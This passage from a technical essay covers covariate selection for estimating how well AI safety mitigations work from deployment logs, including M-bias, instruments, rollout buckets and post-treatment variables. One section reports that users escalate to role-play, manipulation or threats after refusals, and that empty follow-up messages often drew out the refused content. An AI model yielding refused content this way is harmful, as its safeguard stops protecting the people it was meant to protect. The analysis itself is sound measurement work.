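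Rubin did not join this near-agreement. In a later article, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell*, he cited his 2009 reply for an example of the bad practical advice that causal graphs can prompt. Some younger statisticians accept the mathematics but lean towards his view. In *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) judged that "in an uncertain world, adjustment is more likely to help than hurt", but still recommended checking, where possible, whether it might introduce material bias. The letters did not settle how large that bias tends to be, which has to be calculated.

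### Three rules and what each one assumes

In 2011 Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed the disjunctive cause criterion, which says to adjust for every pre-treatment covariate that is a cause of the treatment, the outcome, or both. Häggström (2016), in *Data-Driven Confounder Selection via Markov and Bayesian Networks*, describes it as an attempt to mediate between the two sides. Comparing it with two older rules, as Guo and colleagues do, helps show its advantages.

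Let R stand for all the pre-treatment covariates in the log. An analyst might assume any of the following about R, from the strongest claim to the weakest:

1. R is complete. It contains every relevant pre-treatment covariate, including every common cause of any two variables in the problem.
2. R as a whole is sufficient.
3. Some subset of R is sufficient. The subset may be empty.

Completeness implies that R is sufficient, and if R is sufficient then trivially some subset of it is. Without at least the weakest assumption, no choice of covariates from the log can remove the confounding. The rules differ in how much of this they need:

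| Rule | Covariates to adjust for | Guaranteed to work if |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-treatment covariates | all of R | R is sufficient (Proposition 3) |
| Common causes only | members of R that cause both the mitigation and harm | R is complete (Proposition 2) |
| Disjunctive cause criterion | members of R that cause the mitigation, harm or both | some subset of R is sufficient (Proposition 4) |

"Cause" here includes indirect causes. For the common-cause rule, though, analysts usually count a variable as a cause of harm only if it affects harm by some route other than the mitigation. Otherwise, everything that influences the router would count as a common cause whenever the router had any effect on harm.

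Adjusting for all of R needs more than the weakest assumption because, in the M-structure, the empty set is sufficient but R is not. The common-cause rule fails for the opposite reason. If the log records the type of request but not the news in the earlier path filter ← news → type of request → harm, the rule leaves out type of request because it does not affect the filter. Yet adjusting for it would have removed all the confounding. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, therefore calls the pre-treatment rule too liberal and the common-cause rule too conservative. The disjunctive criterion gives the right answer in both cases, since it excludes the collider in the M-structure, which causes neither treatment nor outcome, and includes type of request, which causes harm.

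Suppose an analyst adjusts for every recorded cause of the mitigation or of harm, but a back-door path remains open.

- Any collider on that path must be in the adjustment set or affect something in it, since otherwise it would block the path. Either way, the collider is itself a cause of the mitigation or of harm.
- From every other variable on the path, the arrows lead to one of these colliders or to an end of the path. So these variables are also causes of the mitigation or of harm.
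- If the log had recorded any of these other variables, the analyst would have adjusted for it, and that would have blocked the path. The log therefore contains none of them.

The remaining path runs through unrecorded variables that meet only at colliders that cause the mitigation or harm. No choice of recorded covariates can deal with such a path. For example, if the M-structure also has an arrow from the middle covariate to the outcome, adjusting for that covariate opens the path through U₁ and U₂, while not adjusting for it leaves treatment ← U₁ → covariate → outcome open. So whenever the disjunctive criterion fails, every other subset of the recorded covariates fails too. The proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that no effects cancel so exactly that they hide a connection in the graph.

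An analyst needs to make far fewer decisions to apply the disjunctive criterion than to draw a full graph. With nine pre-treatment covariates, the analyst makes eighteen yes-or-no judgments, two for each. A full graph would also require a decision about each of the 36 pairs of covariates, and about anything relevant that the log omits. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen write that the criterion differs from ordinary social science practice in its burden of proof. Social scientists often have to justify each covariate they include, but under the criterion they would have to justify each one they discard.

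However, when no subset of the log is sufficient, the disjunctive criterion can leave a larger bias than adjusting for everything would, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The criterion's guarantee assumes that some subset is sufficient, so someone who believes, with good reason, that every deployment log lacks some confounder has little reason to rely on it.

### VanderWeele's two amendments

VanderWeele's 2019 revision is meant for that less comfortable situation. He keeps the disjunctive criterion and makes two changes.

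The first is to drop any variable known to be an instrument, meaning one that affects the treatment and is linked to the outcome only through the treatment. Adjusting for an instrument can amplify any confounding that remains. The analyst needs considerable knowledge to rule out both a direct effect on the outcome and any indirect connection, and VanderWeele expects such cases to be rare. They may be less rare in deployment logs than in medicine, because an operator who staggered a launch by drawing account numbers at random knows exactly why some accounts got the mitigation early.

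The second change is to include proxies for unrecorded common causes, even when the proxy causes nothing. Such a proxy is in effect a confounder measured with error, and adjusting for it usually reduces bias. VanderWeele limits this to proxies for variables that affect both treatment and outcome. This excludes a variable that reflects one unrecorded cause of the treatment and a different unrecorded cause of the outcome, which is the M-structure again.

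### Ten log variables under five rules

Suppose an operator has deleted the prompts and wants to evaluate a router from the remaining logs. The router applies the mitigation according to the risk score, the date, the user's past flags, the country and the app version. Some employers also switch the mitigation on for their staff. Whether an output is harmful depends on the prompt, its language, the date (because the underlying model changed) and any custom instructions from the user, which the router doesn't read. Country affects language. Older accounts have had more time to collect flags, and users with past flags word their later prompts differently. Before deleting the prompts, the operator ran a classifier that gave each one a topic label.

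The remaining covariate is two-factor login, which plays the role of the seat belt in this example. Employers who switch on the mitigation also require two-factor login. Technically skilled users choose it themselves, and they are also the people who write custom instructions. The log records neither the employers' policies nor the users' skill.

| Log variable | Assumed role | Smallest set | All pre-treatment | Common causes | Disjunctive | Disjunctive, amended |
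|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | affects routing; reflects the prompt | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Date | affects routing and harm | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Past flags | affects routing and harm | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Country | affects routing, and harm through language | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Account age | affects both, through past flags | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt language | affects harm | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
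| App version | affects routing; an instrument | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| Topic label | affects neither; reflects the prompt | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| Two-factor login | affects neither; a collider | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Final conversation length | the mitigation can change it | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Covariates kept** | | 4 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Sufficient?** | | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

All five rules exclude the conversation's final length, because the mitigation may have shortened or prolonged it. All five include date, past flags and country, although the smallest set could use language instead of country.

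The common-cause rule wrongly excludes the risk score, the most important covariate in the table. The score affects harm only through the router, so it is not a common cause of routing and harm. But because the prompts are no longer available, the score is the only recorded variable that can block the path from the router back through the prompt to harm. An analyst who leaves it out would find that the router appears to increase harm.

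The score and the app version both affect routing, and neither affects harm directly. The app version is an instrument here, but the score is not, because the prompt affects both the score and harm. An analyst who carelessly applied VanderWeele's first amendment by dropping every variable that "only affects routing" would drop both.

Adjusting for all nine pre-treatment covariates fails only because they include two-factor login. The resulting error may be small, since its size depends on how strongly employers' policies and users' skill are tied to the login setting, to routing and to harm.

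If the log had also recorded the prompts, the employers' policies and the users' technical skill, R would be complete and every rule in the table would give a sufficient set. Häggström shows the same pattern with two graphs of ten covariates each. In the first, those ten are the only variables that matter, and every rule works. The second adds three unobserved variables. There, the common-cause rule omits a necessary covariate and the pre-treatment rule includes a collider, but the back-door and disjunctive criteria still work.

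All five fail if the router also has the keyword rule considered earlier, which ignores the score. The deleted prompt then affects both routing and harm along paths that no recorded variable blocks. Adjusting for the topic label becomes valuable because the label captures part of what the prompt contained. Adjusting for app version becomes a risk. VanderWeele's amendments were written for these circumstances and will probably improve the estimate, but they no longer provide a guarantee.

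### Building the graph one question at a time

Each of these rules, except the one that relies on a full graph, starts from a fixed list of recorded covariates. That suits an analyst who has inherited a log, but not an operator deciding before a launch what the log should contain. Guo and colleagues think looking for common causes is sensible at this stage, since recording all of them would be enough. The disjunctive criterion is too liberal for planning because very many things affect either routing or harm.

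Guo and Zhao's iterative graph expansion, the pair-by-pair procedure from the case for small sets, is also meant for planning. The analyst draws a graph in which a dashed line joins any two variables that might still be confounded. After naming covariates that control for a pair's common causes, the analyst erases that pair's line and draws dashed lines from each new covariate to every other variable. If no covariates can control for the common causes, the analyst makes the line solid and leaves it in the graph.

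Guo and Zhao demonstrate this on a graph known as the butterfly, in which one covariate is both a confounder and a collider. In a log, it might look like this. Past flags affect both routing and harm, country affects flags and routing, and account type affects flags and harm. Adjusting for nothing leaves flags as a confounder. Adjusting for flags alone opens the path mitigation ← country → flags ← account type → harm. The analyst could proceed as follows:

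1. For the mitigation and harm, name past flags. The line between the two goes, and dashed lines now join flags to each of them.
2. For flags and harm, name account type. That line goes too, and dashed lines join account type to flags, to the mitigation and to harm.
3. For account type and harm, decide that they have no common cause, and erase the line.

No line now reaches harm, so {past flags, account type} is sufficient. If the analyst had worked on the line between past flags and the mitigation at the second step, they would have arrived at {past flags, country}, the only other minimal set. Either way, the analyst never has to examine one of the confounding relationships.

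Guo and Zhao also prove that an analyst who correctly names every minimal choice of covariates at each step will find every minimal sufficient set. The analyst has to recognise common causes and mediators, but need not know the rules for reading graphs. The procedure cannot supply a common cause that nobody thinks of. An engineer who forgets the keyword rule will erase a line that should have stayed, and end up with the same insufficient set as a colleague who forgot the arrow.

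### Trimming the list by statistical test

Analysts who begin with a long list of covariates may shorten it by backward elimination. They fit a model of the outcome with all the covariates, then repeatedly remove those that show too little association with the outcome. VanderWeele notes that the final set is sufficient to control for confounding if the full set was and if every removal was correct, but significance tests do not ensure correct removals. He also observes that if the sample is large enough to fit the full model, there may be no reason to remove any covariates.

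*A comparison of full model specification and backward elimination of potential confounders* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) compares adjusting for every candidate covariate with trimming the set by backward elimination, across 3,960 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had 24 correlated covariates, of which 12 to 24 were true confounders and the rest were instruments, predictors of the outcome, or noise. Samples ranged from 250 to 6,667 observations, and the outcome occurred in 3% or 20% of them. The comparison used mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, which penalises both bias and imprecision.

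Trimming rarely reduced the error, and never by more than 3%. It gave a lower error than the full model in 112 scenarios (2.8%) for the odds ratio and 47 for the risk ratio. In the worst scenarios, it raised the error by 27% and 31%. Of the 112 scenarios where trimming helped, 100 included at least three pure instruments, which fits VanderWeele's advice to drop instruments. The bias from trimming averaged only 0.03 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.56 for a model that adjusted for nothing.

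Trimming covariates can also make a result look more precise than it is. Luijken and colleagues used simulated data based on a study of heart-surgery patients, in which backward elimination removed 8 of 23 covariates. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio narrowed from 2.10–10.01 in the full model to 1.99–7.77 in the trimmed one. But the second interval was calculated as if the covariates had been chosen in advance, when they had been selected using the same data. When the researchers repeated the selection in each of 500 resamples, the interval became 2.10–11.25, which is wider than the full model's.

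These results support only one part of the inclusive view, that a reasonable list of suspected confounders is better left whole than cut down by significance tests. They do not bear on Shrier's question, because Luijken and colleagues assumed that the list contained no colliders or mediators, so two-factor login could not have appeared in their simulations. They also assumed that the list omitted no confounder and that the model had the right mathematical form. They did not compare the full model with a small set of covariates derived from a correct graph, which is what the other camp recommends. The 24 covariates are also far fewer than the thousand or more that an analyst can extract from the text of a prompt.

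## What one more covariate does to bias and precision

In the ten-variable log, adjusting for two-factor login adds bias, while omitting the risk score fails to remove bias that is already there. The dispute over whether to use large or small covariate sets is partly about which mistake does more harm, and we can calculate the bias from each in simple linear models. All the covariates considered here took their values before the mitigation acted.

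Suppose an analyst scales every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, and all effects are straight lines. A link of 0.5 then means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the variable it affects by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that the mitigation does nothing, so any effect the analyst finds is bias. If the analyst adjusts for one covariate Z by linear regression, the estimated effect of A on Y is

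[Cov(A, Y) − Cov(A, Z) × Cov(Z, Y)] / [1 − Cov(A, Z)²].

Cov is covariance, which on this scale equals correlation. Multiplying the links along each open path between two variables and adding the products gives their covariance.

### The size of M-bias

In the M-structure, A ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, let the links be a, b, c and d from left to right. Z is the collider, like two-factor login, and U₁ and U₂ are its unrecorded causes. Z blocks the only path between A and Y, so Cov(A, Y) = 0. A and Z share the cause U₁, so Cov(A, Z) = ab. Z and Y share U₂, so Cov(Z, Y) = cd. Adjusting for Z therefore gives

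−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

If all the links are positive, this bias makes a useless mitigation look as if it prevents harm. It is usually small because it is a product of four numbers below one, whereas an ordinary confounder needs only two links:

| Strength of every link | M-bias from adjusting for the collider | Bias from omitting a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.008 | 0.09 |
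| 0.5 | −0.067 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.316 | 0.49 |

Omitting the confounder causes eleven times as much bias as adjusting for the collider when the links are 0.3, but only about one and a half times as much when they are 0.7.

The table favours the inclusive camp when M-bias is compared with confounding. But a developer also needs to know how M-bias compares with the mitigation's effect, which is tiny on this scale because harm is rare. In the first router example, the true average effect of −0.34 percentage points is about −0.02 on this scale. Even the link between message risk and harm is only 0.18, though harm rates differ 25-fold. If U₂ had a link that strong to harm and the other three links were 0.3, M-bias would be −0.005, a quarter of the true effect. If the other three were 0.5, it would be −0.024, more than the whole effect.

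### Colliders that are also confounders

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, derived this formula and then asked what happens when the M-structure is not exact. U₁ and U₂ are often traits of the same person, so they are likely to be correlated. If their correlation is ρ, ignoring Z leaves a bias of adρ, and adjusting for Z changes it to

[adρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − abcd] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²].

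When all five numbers are 0.2, adjusting for Z reduces the bias from 0.0080 to 0.0057. Z now acts partly as a proxy for the confounding between the hidden causes. If only one of those causes affects Z, adjusting for Z never increases the bias.

Z may also be a confounder, which makes the graph a butterfly. Let e be the link from Z to A and f the link from Z to Y. The bias is abf + cde + ef without adjusting for Z and −abcd / (1 − (ab + e)²) after adjusting. Adjusting reduces the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017 when every link is 0.2, and from 0.50 to −0.14 when every link is 0.5. Ding and Miratrix found that adjusting gave the smaller bias in 74.9% of the possible range when all six links were equal, and in 71.2% when e and f could differ from the rest. These percentages describe areas on a graph of possible values, not the odds that adjusting helps in a real log, where some values are far more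 likely than others.

They also returned to the example of seat belts and smoking. Attitudes to health, which Pearl had linked only to seat-belt use and lung disease, probably affect smoking as well. If an arrow is added from those attitudes to smoking and all the links are equally strong, adjusting for seat-belt use is always better than ignoring it.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their algebra but rejected their conclusion. He compared pure M-bias with adρ, the confounding an analyst might hope to remove. By his formula, M-bias is 20% to 30% of that confounding when the links and ρ are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 69% to 92% when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. (Pearl printed 93.7% to 137% for the stronger links, which does not follow from the formula.) He also pointed out that Ding and Miratrix had mostly considered positive links, though he saw no reason to expect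 positive correlations to be more common than negative ones. If the product bcρ is negative, M-bias and confounding reinforce each other instead of cancelling, and adjusting makes the bias worse.

In their reply, Ding and Miratrix agreed that negative correlations are common but argued that a negative bcρ is unusual, because it requires hidden causes that push Z in opposite directions while being positively related to each other. None of the published examples they examined had this pattern. Even then, the increase in bias is modest when the links are weak. With links of 0.2, they put it at about 17%, though their formula gives 13%. They conceded that M-bias can be large in nearly deterministic systems but said these are fairly rare in the social sciences.

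Strong links are not rare in software. An employer's policy can switch on both the mitigation and two-factor login for all staff. Suppose this makes a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, while technical skill has a link of 0.5 to the login setting and only 0.05 to harm. M-bias is then −0.02, as large as the mitigation's effect in the router example. The reassurance from social science therefore applies to covariates that reflect users' habits, but much less to settings that an administrator or a program controls.

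Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, let every link vary separately, with either sign, over millions of combinations:

| Structure | Adjusting better by at least 0.05 | Little difference | Adjusting worse by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-structure with correlated causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Butterfly | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Butterfly with correlated causes | 50% | 41% | 9% |

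Pearl was thus roughly right about the M-structure with correlated causes, and Ding and Miratrix were right about the butterfly. In the last row, which is the most realistic, adjusting removed an average of 0.23 of bias where it helped by at least 0.05, but added an average of 2.42 where it hurt. An increase that large is possible only if the covariate's correlation with the treatment exceeds 0.9, which again suggests looking hardest at covariates that nearly determine who gets the mitigation. Thoemmes still recommends drawing a graph, although he describes spending many hours on one with colleagues studying chronic pain and depression, and then adjusting for every pre-treatment covariate.

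Simulations with yes-or-no variables support the same conclusion. In *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies*, Liu, Brookhart and colleagues simulated large cohort studies under 178 scenarios. According to Ding and Miratrix, M-bias had little impact in most of them unless the collider was very strongly associated with its hidden causes.

### Adjusting for an instrument

In a linear model, an instrument creates no bias of its own, and it is possible to calculate how far adjusting for one amplifies the confounding that remains. Let a now be the link from an instrument Z to the mitigation, and let a hidden confounder have links b to the mitigation and c to harm. An analyst who ignores Z has a bias of bc. Since Z is unrelated to harm when the mitigation does nothing, Cov(Z, Y) = 0, and the regression formula gives

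bc / (1 − a²).

When b = c = 0.3, the bias rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if a = 0.8, but only to 0.099 if a = 0.3.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, explains the increase by looking at what makes treatment vary. In the example with a = 0.8, the instrument Z accounts for 64% of the variance in the mitigation and the hidden confounder for 9%. Comparing only messages with the same value of Z removes the 64%, which does not bias the estimate, so the confounder then accounts for a quarter (9/36) of the remaining variance. Pearl also shows that in non-linear models, adjusting for an instrument can occasionally reduce bias, or create it where there was none.

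Restricting the data can amplify bias even when no model includes an instrument. An analyst might, for example, discard messages from old versions of the app because they could never have received the mitigation. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* points out that if the reason for being untreatable is an instrument, this restriction is a form of adjusting for it and can amplify any remaining confounding.

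The best argument for including more covariates is that adjusting for an instrument usually does little harm. Myers, Rassen and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of adjusting for instrumental variables on bias and precision*, ran two simulation studies with perfect instruments, near-instruments (which predict treatment strongly and the outcome weakly) and ordinary confounders. Adjusting for an instrument or near-instrument could increase both bias and variance, but in most scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. They concluded that reducing unmeasured confounding should come first, even at the risk of including an instrument. That advice is reasonable for medical records, where few variables nearly determine treatment, but a deployment log may well contain a variable that does.

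The log often isn't enough to tell whether a covariate Z is an instrument or a confounder. Pearl notes that when another confounder is hidden and the treatment is continuous, the two cases can produce data that look exactly the same. Telling them apart requires knowing how the system assigned the mitigation.

### Using the rollout bucket as an instrument

A rollout bucket is the group of accounts that gets a new feature at the same stage of a launch. If the operator fills the buckets at random, the bucket is a poor covariate but a good instrument. The instrumental estimate is

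Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(A, Z).

For two buckets, this is the difference between their harm rates divided by the difference between their shares of treated messages. The method works because random buckets have the same mix of users, so a difference in harm can only come from the mitigation. Dividing by the difference in treated shares adjusts for the messages in each bucket that did not follow the plan.

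Suppose half of all accounts are in an early bucket and half in a late one. The messages and harm rates are the same as in the first router example, so the true effect is again −0.34 percentage points, but the log does not record risk. Staff can override the default for particular accounts, and they tend to favour the mitigation where they have seen trouble. The mitigation covers 98% of high-risk and 90% of low-risk messages in the early bucket, and 10% and 2% in the late one. Overall, the early bucket has 90.8% coverage and a harm rate of 0.354%, and the late bucket has 2.8% coverage and a harm rate of 0.653%. The instrumental estimate is (0.354 − 0.653) / (0.908 − 0.028) = −0.34 percentage points, which matches the true effect.

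| How the analyst uses the bucket | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | −0.24 |
| Adjusts for it | +0.18 |
| Uses it as an instrument | −0.34 |

Adjusting for the bucket makes a good mitigation look harmful. Within a bucket, treatment varies only because of staff decisions, which made high-risk messages more likely to be treated. In the late bucket, 36% of treated messages are high-risk, compared with 9% of untreated ones.

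The instrumental estimate equals the average effect here because the bucket changes coverage by the same 88 points for high-risk and low-risk messages. In general, it measures the effect only on messages whose treatment depends on the bucket. If staff had switched the mitigation on for nearly all high-risk messages in both buckets, the estimate would mostly reflect low-risk messages, where there is little harm to prevent.

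The bucket must also affect harm in no other way, which is doubtful if early accounts received a redesigned app at the same time. Zawadzki and Gillen (2023), in *Choosing the Right Approach at the Right Time*, compared the three uses of such a variable when it has a direct link d to the outcome. Ignoring it gives a bias of bc + ad, adjusting for it gives bc / (1 − a²), and using it as an instrument gives d / a. With b = c = 0.3, their formulas produce these biases:

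| Link a to the mitigation | Direct link d to harm | Ignore | Adjust | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

A small direct link to harm is tolerable only when the instrument is strong. The formulas also imply that, when all the links are positive, adjusting for a variable gives less bias than ignoring it exactly when adjusting also gives less bias than using the variable as an instrument. With a = 0.8, both are true once d exceeds 0.2, which is two-thirds of the hidden confounder's link to harm.

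More data does not remove the bias from an invalid instrument. In simulations reported in *Assessing causal treatment effect estimation when using large observational datasets*, a small direct effect of the instrument on the outcome biased the estimates even with 200,000 records, and stronger direct effects produced precise but wrong estimates. A valid instrument needs more data when its link to the treatment is weak. In the linear model, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/a², where a is the strength of that link, so an instrument with a link of 0.1 needs 64 times as many messages as one with a link of 0.8 to reach the same precision.

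### Which sufficient set is most precise

Two covariate sets that both remove all confounding can still differ in precision. For a linear regression, Runge gives a formula whose square is the variance of the estimate,

Var(Y | A, C) / (n × Var(A | C)),

where n is the number of messages. The numerator is the variation in harm that the mitigation and the covariates leave unexplained, so a covariate that predicts harm improves precision. One with a link of 0.5 to harm and none to the mitigation reduces the variance by a quarter. The denominator contains the variation in the mitigation that the covariates leave unexplained, and this variation is what the analyst learns from. A covariate that predicts only the mitigation uses it up. Adjusting for an instrument with a link of 0.8 leaves 36% of it, and the analyst then needs 2.8 times as many messages for the same precision.

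Henckel, Perković and Maathuis proved for linear models that one sufficient set has the lowest variance in large samples, however strong the links are. Rotnitzky and Smucler extended the result to models of any form. Both results assume a known graph with no hidden variables. The lecture notes *Efficient adjustment* explain how to find this optimal set:

1. List the variables on causal paths from A to Y, including Y but not A.
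2. Collect the direct causes of everything on that list.
3. Remove A and the listed variables themselves.

In the router graph from the case for small sets, the only variable on the list is Y, and its direct causes other than A are the prompt P and the date D. The optimal set, which is the most precise, is therefore {P, D}, and it is also minimal. If users' custom instructions also affect harm but have no connection with routing, the optimal set includes them too, even though {P, D} already removes all confounding. The optimal set is then no longer minimal, but it still excludes instruments, as it always does.

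The choice between minimal sets also affects precision. With the invented rates from that example, an analyst who adjusts for the risk score and date, {S, D}, needs 17% more messages for the same precision than one who adjusts for {P, D}, because the score is closely tied to routing. Adjusting for {P, S, D} requires 15% more than {P, D}. In a big log, the extra 15% is worth accepting because the larger set protects against an arrow left out of the causal diagram.

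According to the lecture notes, the optimal set cannot be found without looking at outcomes, which conflicts with Rubin's rule against using outcomes to design a study. An operator could avoid this conflict by using an older log to learn which variables predict harm. When some variables are hidden, a single optimal set may not exist, although Runge found that one did in more than 90% of his randomly generated set-ups.

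The optimal set for the average effect also may not be the most precise set for the effect on the messages that received the mitigation. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) proves that no rule based on the graph alone can always pick the most precise set for the effect on treated messages. When the mitigation reaches fewer than half of the messages, adding a covariate that predicts harm among untreated messages can reduce precision. In 10 of 49 random structures with four covariates, the best set for the average effect was not the best for the effect on the treated, and using it raised the variance by 2.9% to 25.9%.

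### Many messages, few harmful outputs

In a small sample, the most accurate set may not even be sufficient. In *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*, Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025) looked for the set with the lowest mean squared error. In one of their simulated models, the optimal set for large samples had an error of 0.0064 with 100 observations, while a set that omitted one of its two confounders had an error of 0.0002. That comparison uses the true model, which an analyst does not have, and when they chose the set from the data, the error was 0.0048. They also proved that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, adding an instrument always increases the error.

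Their variance formula divides by n − k − 3 instead of n, where k is the number of covariates. If we adjust for the 1,024 numbers that Kireyev extracted from each opening message, the smaller divisor alone would raise the variance by about 1% in a log of 100,000 messages and double it in a log of 2,000.

However, the estimate depends mainly on the harmful outputs, so the number of messages makes a log look more informative than it is. The first router example has 100,000 messages but only 471 harmful outputs. Nine of these are among treated low-risk messages, and each counts ten times in the weighted total. Chance variation in that count of nine produces about three-quarters of the variance in the estimated harm rate with the mitigation. The estimate of 340 fewer harmful outputs per 100,000 messages has a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 460.

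When harm is rare, there is also less reason to add a covariate merely because it predicts harm. Message risk is an important confounder in that example, but it explains only 3% of the variance in harm because most high-risk messages still get harmless responses. Adding an equally strong predictor unrelated to routing would reduce the number of messages needed for the same precision by about 3%. The loss of precision from adding a covariate that predicts the mitigation does not shrink in the same way when harm is rare.

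With 10 million messages of the same kind, the interval would narrow to about 328 to 352. The M-bias of −0.005 calculated earlier would shift the estimate by about 90, seven times the new margin of error. An analyst with that much data should accept some loss of precision to remove a plausible confounder, and should worry more about colliders and instruments than about the number of covariates. But the same log might contain only ten cases of an especially serious harm. For that harm, random error would exceed all but the largest biases, and a model with hundreds of covariates would have far more coefficients than harmful outputs to estimate them from.

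## Covariates that the mitigation itself has changed

M-bias and bias from instruments both concern covariates whose values were set before the mitigation acted. Neither camp would adjust for a variable that the mitigation could have changed, because this can remove part of the effect or create a false one. The rule is hard to apply to a deployment log because a column's name rarely shows when its values were set.

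### Why these variables are hard to spot

If the database keeps one running total of flags per user account, every message from that account carries the total from the day the analyst extracted the data. That total includes flags raised after the message, and the mitigation may have reduced their number. Account status and subscription plan have the same problem. A topic label is safe if the classifier was given only the prompt, but a label based on the whole conversation partly describes the mitigated replies.

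Some mitigations, such as a router, make a separate decision about each message. A user's fourth prompt comes before the router's decision about the fourth message but after its decision about the third, so the prompt is a pre-treatment covariate for the fourth decision and a post-treatment variable for the third.

VanderWeele notes that statistics alone generally cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator. In his example, a study of exercise and heart disease records body mass index at the same time as exercise. Heavy people may exercise less, but exercise also reduces weight, so body mass index could be a cause or a result of exercise. He recommends taking covariates from the survey wave before the one that measures the treatment, and also adjusting for the earlier level of the treatment. An operator can do better than most surveys by storing each flag as a separate event with a timestamp,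 which lets an analyst reconstruct the flag count at any moment.

### Conversation length

Suppose a mitigation makes users less inclined to carry on, so that the share of long conversations falls from 40% to 20%. Harm occurs in 5% of long conversations and 1% of short ones, with or without the mitigation. The overall share of conversations with harm is then

- without the mitigation, 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%
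- with the mitigation, 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The mitigation's whole benefit comes from shortening conversations, so adjusting for length removes that benefit from the estimate. An analyst who makes this adjustment finds the same rate with and without the mitigation, 5% in long conversations and 1% in short ones, and wrongly concludes that the mitigation does nothing.

An analyst may reasonably ask whether the mitigation makes replies safer in conversations of a given length. This is a question about a direct effect, the part of the mitigation's effect that does not pass through length. Adjusting for length measures that effect only if no unrecorded variable affects both length and harm, and users' intentions probably affect both.

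Suppose that length has no influence on harm. A fifth of conversations come from determined users, who always write at length and obtain harmful output 9% of the time. The rest come from casual users, who obtain it 1% of the time. The mitigation reduces the share of casual conversations that are long from a quarter to zero. Without the mitigation, the log looks as it did before: 40% of conversations are long, with harm in 5% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. With the mitigation, only determined users have long conversations, so the harm rate in long conversations rises to 9%. The overall rate stays at 2.6% because the mitigation has no effect on harm, but adjusting for length makes the mitigation appear to increase it.

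The unadjusted comparison is correct in both cases if the two groups were comparable to begin with. Adjusting for length hides a real benefit in one case and makes the mitigation look harmful when it isn't in the other. Data from before the launch cannot show which case applies.

### What users do after a refusal

Many mitigations work partly by refusing requests, and users react to refusals. Kireyev found that a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of the 13 samples he could measure precisely. In the other 6, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

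He also used a language model to classify 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal. Among those that weren't empty, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to tactics such as role-play, manipulation or threats. Only 6.5% of the messages sent after the model had complied used such tactics. In one sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained what the model had just refused to provide.

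Some users take a refused request to another chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of refusals in mental-health conversations, describes a participant who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after being refused, and others who came to accept the refusal. The study does not measure how common each reaction is, but any harm that moves to another company's chatbot will be missing from the first company's log.

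These reactions make later prompts unsuitable as covariates. If an analyst matches messages on how aggressive the current prompt is, some treated users will be people who became aggressive after a refusal provoked them, while their untreated matches were aggressive from the start. Replaying the conversation with a different model does not fix this, because the user's next message was a response to the original reply.

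Retries also increase the number of messages, which affects any rate calculated per message. Suppose 1,000 users each make a request that the model would always answer harmfully without the mitigation. With it, the model refuses 75% of the time, and refused users try up to three more times. They send about 2,734 messages in total and obtain 684 harmful answers. The mitigation has reduced harmful answers per message by 75%, but per original request by only 32%. If every refused user had given up after the first refusal, there would have been 250 harmful answers.

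The average effect over "all messages" is well defined only if the same messages would exist with and without the mitigation. When users retry, an analyst can count harm per user or per original request instead. An adjustment borrowed from another product is unlikely to work, because different groups of users respond differently to refusals. Kireyev estimated that refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

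### Logs that keep only flagged messages

Some operators store or grade only the messages that a classifier has flagged. Suppose a mitigation reduces flags from 1,000 to 400 per 100,000 messages, and harmful outputs among them from 100 to 60:

| Per 100,000 messages | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 1,000 | 400 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 100 | 60 |
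| Harmful share of flagged messages | 10% | 15% |
| Harmful outputs per message | 0.10% | 0.06% |

If every harmful output gets a flag, the mitigation has reduced harm by 40%. But an analyst who sees only flagged messages will see the harm rate rise from 10% to 15%. The mitigation prevented a larger share of mild cases than of serious ones, so the remaining flagged messages are worse on average.

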